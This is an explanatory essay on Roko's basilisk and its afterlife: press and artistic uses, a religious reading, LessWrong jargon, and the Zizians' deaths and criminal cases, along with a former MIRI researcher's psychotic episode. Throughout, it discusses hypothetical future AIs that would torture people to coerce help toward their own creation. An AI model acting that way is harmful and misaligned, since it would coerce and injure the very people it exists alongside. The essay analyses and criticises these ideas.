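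The Conversation explained the story to its readers after Musk and Grimes appeared together at the Met Gala in 2018. In its account, the AI may punish people "for eternity" if they do not help build it, and Newcomb's predictor might be someone with a time machine. The article says the paradox lies in whether the player believes the predictor is infallible. But Newcomb's problem requires neither time travel nor an infallible predictor.

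Later that year Grimes released "We Appreciate Power". Its press release said that anyone who listened to the song would show support for "future General AI overlords", who would then be less likely to delete the listener's offspring. Also in 2018, a theatre festival in Washington staged a play called *Roko's Basilisk* in a Methodist church. "Plaything", a 2025 episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, also refers to the basilisk. By then a writer could mention it without explaining the argument.

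Grimes's press release includes a joke based on the reversed version of Roko's argument, in which people should please the future AI. That version explains why some writers call the basilisk a hyperstition, a word the philosopher Nick Land coined in 1995 for ideas that make themselves real. If people build an AI because they fear it, their fear brings it about. But someone who is frightened and follows Roko's advice will try to prevent that AI. The magazine 421 discusses the basilisk along with witches, the *Terminator* films and the idea that Bitcoin came from the future. It credits Yudkowsky with popularising the argument, but he did so only by banning it, which made it famous.

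Critics of the AI industry also use the basilisk. In July 2026 West Coast Stat Views included it in a week of posts about science fiction, folklore and magic. Two months later Albert Burneko centred an essay on it, *What If We Could Have A Future?* (Defector, 2026). He was responding to two engineers from the AI company Anthropic, who had written on Twitter that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. One put the chance above 10% within the next decade. The other, Jacob Coxon, had left the company, but Burneko complained that most people who issue such warnings keep building AI.

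Burneko thinks these people want the public to accept AI as inevitable, so that everyone argues about how to build it instead of whether to. He sees the same "basic trick" in the basilisk, where people are told to adapt to one imagined future as if it were settled, although they could decide together to prevent it.

This is a good objection to the popular version of the argument, which assumes that somebody will build the AI. It doesn't apply to Roko's own conclusion, since he also thought that people could and should refuse to build that kind of AI. Burneko offers no evidence that the basilisk influenced the engineers, so he is using it as a metaphor, not an explanation of their behaviour. His point about inevitability doesn't depend on his dismissal of current AI as "Autocorrect", because if AI is as dangerous as the engineers fear, there is more reason to ask whether anyone should build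 it.

### Singler's religious reading

The anthropologist Beth Singler had made a more careful comparison in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, where she describes the basilisk as implicit religion. She considers how Roko's argument draws on older religious ones, how people on the forum reacted to it, and their expectation that the Singularity will behave like a being with a will. She thinks this matters because AI research has a secular image and because LessWrong contrasts its rationality with the beliefs of "Goddists".

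Most of her sources on the basilisk are public web pages, including Roko's post, Yudkowsky's comments, wiki articles, press coverage and Reddit discussions, two of them from a forum devoted to the basilisk rather than from LessWrong. She also cites a web page about the Game, which you lose whenever you think about it. The comparison fits because the basilisk argument was supposed to endanger only people who had heard of it. These sources are good evidence of how people wrote about the basilisk, but not of how many LessWrong users believed in it. In the 2016 survey, only about 5% accepted the argument outright.

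LessWrong users have often made religious comparisons themselves. An old version of the Alignment Forum's entry on Omega calls the more powerful kind of Omega "roughly equivalent to the God of traditional theism", with some exceptions. In March 2009, a post called "You May Already Be A Sinner" compared Newcomb's problem to the Calvinist doctrine of predestination. In that doctrine, God has already decided who is saved, so living well cannot earn salvation, but it may be a sign of having been chosen. *Who's afraid of acausal trades?* accepts that acausal trade is a lot like prayer, and suggests that religious practice may be the oldest and most widespread form of acausal trade.

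These examples support Singler's claim that the ideas take a religious form, but they fit less well with the word "implicit", since the writers made the comparisons openly. On LessWrong, comparing an argument to Pascal's wager is also often a way of rejecting it. One commenter on the post about apples did this, pointing out that for every trading partner somebody tells you about, there may be any number of rivals who want something else.

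Auerbach had gone further than Singler in his 2014 Slate article, writing that Yudkowsky and much of LessWrong expected the singularity to produce a machine version of God. This claim about people's beliefs needs better evidence than a similarity between two arguments, because someone can expect a very powerful machine without worshipping it.

### What a private vocabulary costs

The terms let people who know them describe positions briefly. "An agent that one-boxes but refuses the counterfactual mugging" describes a position that would otherwise take several paragraphs to explain. Loose use of the terms reduces that benefit, because a reader who sees "acausal" now has to work out whether the writer means agents in separate universes or neighbours who vote.

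A private vocabulary can also make old ideas look new. Omega is Nozick's Being under another name, and Hofstadter described superrational cooperation long before anyone wrote about acausal trade. A guide for Effective Altruism Forum users recommends explaining a technical term, or linking to an explanation, when they first use it, and avoiding the implication that it originated in their community when it did not.

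Newcomers who question the shared assumptions may feel unwelcome. The user who posted *Is Omega Impossible?* complained that LessWrong's readers "karma bomb" short posts that don't answer every objection in advance. A commenter replied that the problem was a long introduction with too little argument after it. In another thread, a user insisted that any predictor better than a coin toss would break causality, and somebody asked whether others were voting him down for disputing a "settled fact". His claim was wrong, since people predict each other's choices better than chance every day. But a newcomer can't tell from the votes alone whether readers objected to the argument or just disliked its conclusion.

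The vocabulary also affects how outsiders see the community. In November 2014, Peter Hurford argued on LessWrong that everyone has a limited number of "weirdness points". Listeners will accept a few strange opinions from one person, but if they hear too many, they stop taking any of them seriously. Hurford advised readers to save their points for the causes that matter most. By this reasoning, someone who wants a government to act on the risks of AI should not begin by talking about Omega.

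Burneko's essay looks like an example of what Hurford feared. He introduces the basilisk, calls the people who discuss it "the most exhausting humans who ever lived", and then dismisses the warnings about extinction as laughable. But he has so many other complaints about the AI industry that he would probably have dismissed the warnings anyway.

Some evidence also counts against the idea of a fixed budget. Asterisk's *Rat Traps* treats rationalist writing as a literary genre and says it has had an "outsized influence in Silicon Valley". The writing's strangeness did not prevent that influence, and may have been part of the appeal for readers like Musk. Hurford's advice makes most sense for people trying to persuade an audience that has no taste for strange ideas.

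Unlike the other terms, the basilisk causes problems that LessWrong's users can't avoid by choosing their words more carefully, because other people now do most of the retelling. Some who hear the story come to the forum for help. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, the moderators hear "once a month or so" from a new user who is worried about the basilisk or something like it.

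## Distress and violence linked to these ideas

Some new users ask LessWrong's moderators for help because the basilisk worries them. A few people connected with the community have had breakdowns or stand accused of murder. The best-known case is the Zizians, a small group that reporters and prosecutors have linked to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont. By late November 2026, no court had convicted anyone over any of those deaths.

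### What Ziz LaSota took from decision theory

Outsiders named the group after Ziz LaSota, a computer engineering graduate who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to join the rationalists. The people called Zizians reject the name and deny having a leader, or even being a group. Besides their interest in decision theory, they believed in strict veganism and anarchism, and thought that the two halves of a person's brain could have different genders and conflicting values.

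On her blog, Sinceriously, LaSota described a fear that resembles Roko's. She had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, a coalition of hostile AIs would torture her until the end of the universe. They would do it to demoralise her and so improve their chances of coming into existence. She trusted her reasoning about such threats but not her gut feelings, and thought the fear would make her less effective.

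In LaSota's scenario, hostile AIs punish people for helping at all, the reverse of Roko's, in which a benevolent AI punishes people for helping too little. Anyone who took both seriously would expect torture whatever they did, so neither threat would give them a reason to act differently. LaSota also had no way to find out what the hostile AIs' real policy was, which is the same obstacle Roko's scenario faces.

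She also took from timeless decision theory (TDT) the rule that one should never yield to coercion, whatever the immediate consequences. If people know that you will always resist, nobody gains by threatening you. The group applied this rule to the rationalists' own institutions, claiming that MIRI had used donors' money to buy off a former staff member who had made accusations against its leaders. If that were true, MIRI would have given in to blackmail, which the inventor of TDT had told his readers not to do.

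According to The Nation (2025), LaSota encouraged her followers to confront the rationalist community and promoted escalating to violence when necessary. In 2019 she and three others protested at an event held by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that grew out of MIRI and runs workshops on reasoning. Some wore robes and masks. Police arrested all four, and the group later accused CFAR's staff of falsely telling the police that the protesters were armed.

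### Where the rule departs from the theories

Nobody has proved that TDT or updateless decision theory (UDT) requires an agent to refuse every threat. A follower of UDT would first ask how many people would ignore such a policy, a question that LaSota's rule leaves out.

Suppose that backing down in a dispute costs you 1 unit and fighting to the end costs you 100. If a reputation for fighting prevents a share d of disputes, the average costs are:

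always back down: 1

always fight: 100 × (1 − d)

Fighting is the better policy only if d is above 99%. A reputation can't deter people who have never heard of it, or who would act the same way if they had. A landlord would seek unpaid rent even from tenants who are hard to frighten, and police officers will stop cars even if they know that some drivers resist.

Refusing to pay a blackmailer is also different from attacking him, and refusal alone denies him his profit. A policy of hurting him as well is a threat of your own, and it deters him only if he knows about it in advance. Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers is much milder, since it has you accept most of them.

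The theories sometimes recommend accepting a terrible loss. In MacAskill's example, functional decision theory recommends taking the box with the bomb, so somebody looking for a reason to hold out whatever the consequences could find one in this literature. But that recommendation depends on a predictor that almost never errs and that responds to your policy, and landlords and border agents are not such predictors.

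### The deaths and the criminal cases

| Date | Who died | Criminal case | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, an associate of LaSota | Two people charged with murder over the attack in which she died | Trial due in January 2027 |
| 31 December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter Michelle charged with first-degree murder and conspiracy | No trial yet; she says she is innocent |
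| 17 January 2025 | Curtis Lind, a landlord | Maximilian Snyder charged with murder | No trial yet |
| 20 January 2025 | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent | Teresa Youngblut charged with murder | No trial yet; she has pleaded not guilty |
| 20 January 2025 | Ophelia Bauckholt, Youngblut's companion | None reported | – |

Lind, who was 80 at the time of the first attack, had let members of the group live on his land in Vallejo, California, and had sued them for unpaid rent. By his account, several people stabbed him repeatedly and left him with a sword through his body. He shot two of them, killing Borhanian. Prosecutors charged two of the alleged attackers with her murder on the theory that their violence had caused Lind to shoot. Lind was stabbed to death in January 2025, before he could testify against them, and prosecutors allege that he was killed to prevent his testimony.

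Three days later, Maland stopped a car in Vermont. According to WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026), prosecutors accuse Youngblut of opening fire on the agents, one of whom shot back, wounding her and killing Bauckholt. PBS's *Leader of Zizians cultlike group linked to 6 killings ordered held* links the two January cases through Youngblut and Snyder, who had applied for a marriage licence two months earlier.

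Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty for Youngblut. As Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, her case went more than a year without a hearing before a judge called the lawyers in on 28 September 2026. The judge was worried about how slowly the government was sharing its evidence with the defence and set another hearing for 23 November.

On 24 June 2026, Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko with murdering her parents. In WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*, the district attorney, Tanner Rouse, admits there is no "smoking gun". His case includes shell casings from her Vermont home that match some found at the scene, and a video in which a visitor to her parents' house says "Mom". PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026) adds that investigators say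 they found a list she had made of mistakes surrounding the killings. Rouse believes she had an accomplice but doesn't know who. Zajko had denied the killings in a 20-page letter that her lawyer released in April 2025, according to CBS News' *Daughter with ties to cultlike group charged in parents' murder in Pennsylvania*.

LaSota is not charged with any of the killings. Police arrested her, Zajko and another associate, Daniel Blank, in Maryland in February 2025, after a landowner found them living in box trucks on his property. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* lists state trespassing, gun and drug charges. LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing firearms while a fugitive, to which she has pleaded not guilty.

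Some of the latest details of LaSota's case come from Andy Ngo, a writer openly hostile to the group. Ngo reports in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* that the state suspended its case against her in August 2026. In November she won permission to defend herself in the federal case, as Fenton (2026) also reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*. On 24 November the judge found her a danger and a flight risk and refused to release her before trial, Ngo reports in *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*.

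LaSota's own writing is strong evidence that she cared about decision theory, but there is much weaker evidence that it led to any killing. The prosecutors' theories, as reported, involve more familiar matters, including a rent dispute, a witness and a daughter's estrangement from her parents. A rule against yielding might help explain why a dispute became violent, but showing this would require evidence of what the people involved were thinking at the time, and no trial has yet tested any such evidence.

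### Jessica Taylor's account

In October 2021, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI until 2017, published the essay "My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR" on LessWrong. It describes a psychotic episode she had in October 2017, after leaving MIRI. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and she spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She had also been taking psychedelic drugs to try to fix several mental problems at once.

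Taylor thought her work had shaped what she feared. At MIRI she was expected to take seriously the possibility that somebody would cause a future AI to torture enormous numbers of people. Her colleagues considered this unlikely but so bad that it should still affect their decisions. During the episode, she imagined that she was creating hell herself. She was afraid of causing the torture rather than of being punished by an AI, so her fear differed from fear of the basilisk and required no acausal reasoning.

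She also blamed secrecy, writing that researchers were told not to ask about one another's projects in case someone had to reveal that theirs was secret. Somebody discouraged her from publishing an estimate of when advanced AI would arrive, saying that discussing it might make AI arrive sooner. These rules were meant to keep dangerous technical knowledge from spreading, whereas Yudkowsky had banned discussion of the basilisk partly to protect readers. Both kinds of secrecy can leave a frightened person with nobody to check their reasoning.

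The essay drew hundreds of comments. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave more weight to a social circle Taylor belonged to outside MIRI. In his view, people in that circle encouraged one another to use drugs and to break free of ordinary ways of thinking, and several of them had become psychotic. Taylor disputed his account and wrote a follow-up, "Occupational Infohazards", about the frightening ideas that came with the job. The two explanations are compatible, since drugs may have helped bring on the episode while her work supplied its content. An essay about one person is not enough to separate their effects.

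### Competing explanations

These ideas can frighten people. LaSota described her fear of hostile AIs, and Roko reported a colleague's nightmares in 2010 and regretted ever learning about such ideas. But the 2016 survey of LessWrong readers suggests that few people who learn about the basilisk react this way.

Isolation and group pressure fit the Zizians' case better. They lived together on boats and later in trucks. Friends of Bauckholt and Youngblut said both had cut off contact before the Vermont shooting. A CFAR employee told the San Francisco Chronicle that LaSota sought out vulnerable and isolated people. Members also tried a form of sleep deprivation that was supposed to let one half of the brain sleep at a time. After one member died by suicide in 2018, an anonymous rationalist blamed the practice. LaSota replied on her blog that the member had not done it correctly.

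Groups like this have formed around very different doctrines. The New York Times and The Boston Globe both compared the Zizians to the Manson Family, which formed decades before timeless decision theory was developed. If isolation and a dominant personality can produce violence without these ideas, the ideas may have given the Zizians their vocabulary more than their motive. But a doctrine that treats every compromise as surrender could still make it harder for members to back down or leave.

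Some people were probably more vulnerable to begin with, as the survey's results for respondents with anxiety disorders suggest. An idea could make such a disorder worse, or it could just give an already anxious person something new to worry about in place of something else. The survey results don't distinguish between these possibilities, and an anxiety diagnosis also doesn't explain why someone would kill.

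The belief that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody is common well beyond the Zizians. Anna Salamon, who co-founded CFAR and knew LaSota, told The New York Times in 2025 that many people around her held it, and that this was already part of the way to the dynamics of a doomsday cult. If the whole future is at stake, almost any sacrifice can seem justified. Evan Ratliff's article in Wired that year describes a similar attitude among the Zizians. They had adopted "heroic responsibility", the idea, from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, that you must make sure a problem gets solved even if it is officially somebody else's job.

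Salamon's explanation doesn't depend on acausal threats, and it would apply to Taylor as well as to LaSota. But thousands of people hold alarming beliefs about AI and live ordinary lives, so the explanation can't be sufficient either.

With so few cases, nobody can say how much each factor contributed. If 2% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, a community of 3,000 would have about 60 cases even if its ideas did no harm, and some of those people would have delusions about AI because they thought about AI a lot. To show that the ideas raise the risk, somebody would have to compare LessWrong's readers with people of similar age, occupation and psychiatric history who had never encountered the ideas. Nobody has published such a comparison. The known cases are also a poor sample, because reporters began looking for breakdowns among rationalists after the killings,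 and people who recovered quietly had little reason to come forward.

### What the community changed

CFAR's staff had doubts about LaSota long before the deaths. Salamon tried to keep LaSota out of one programme because of LaSota's behaviour at earlier events, but a committee overruled Salamon. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after more staff raised concerns. After the 2019 protest, an anonymous rationalist published a warning that called the group a cult and coined the name "Zizians".

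LessWrong's approach to the basilisk has changed more. Its moderators used to delete discussion of the argument, but now they offer new users a page on how to worry less about acausal extortion. Taylor's essay and the arguments about it stayed up, although they dealt with psychosis, secrecy and the fear of creating hell.

In February 2025, Snyder used a jail telephone to dictate a 1,500-word letter addressed to Yudkowsky, and the San Francisco Chronicle reported on it. Snyder said he had once been a follower of Yudkowsky but no longer was. Yudkowsky kept to his policy of not rewarding threats and refused to read the letter, telling the newspaper, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."
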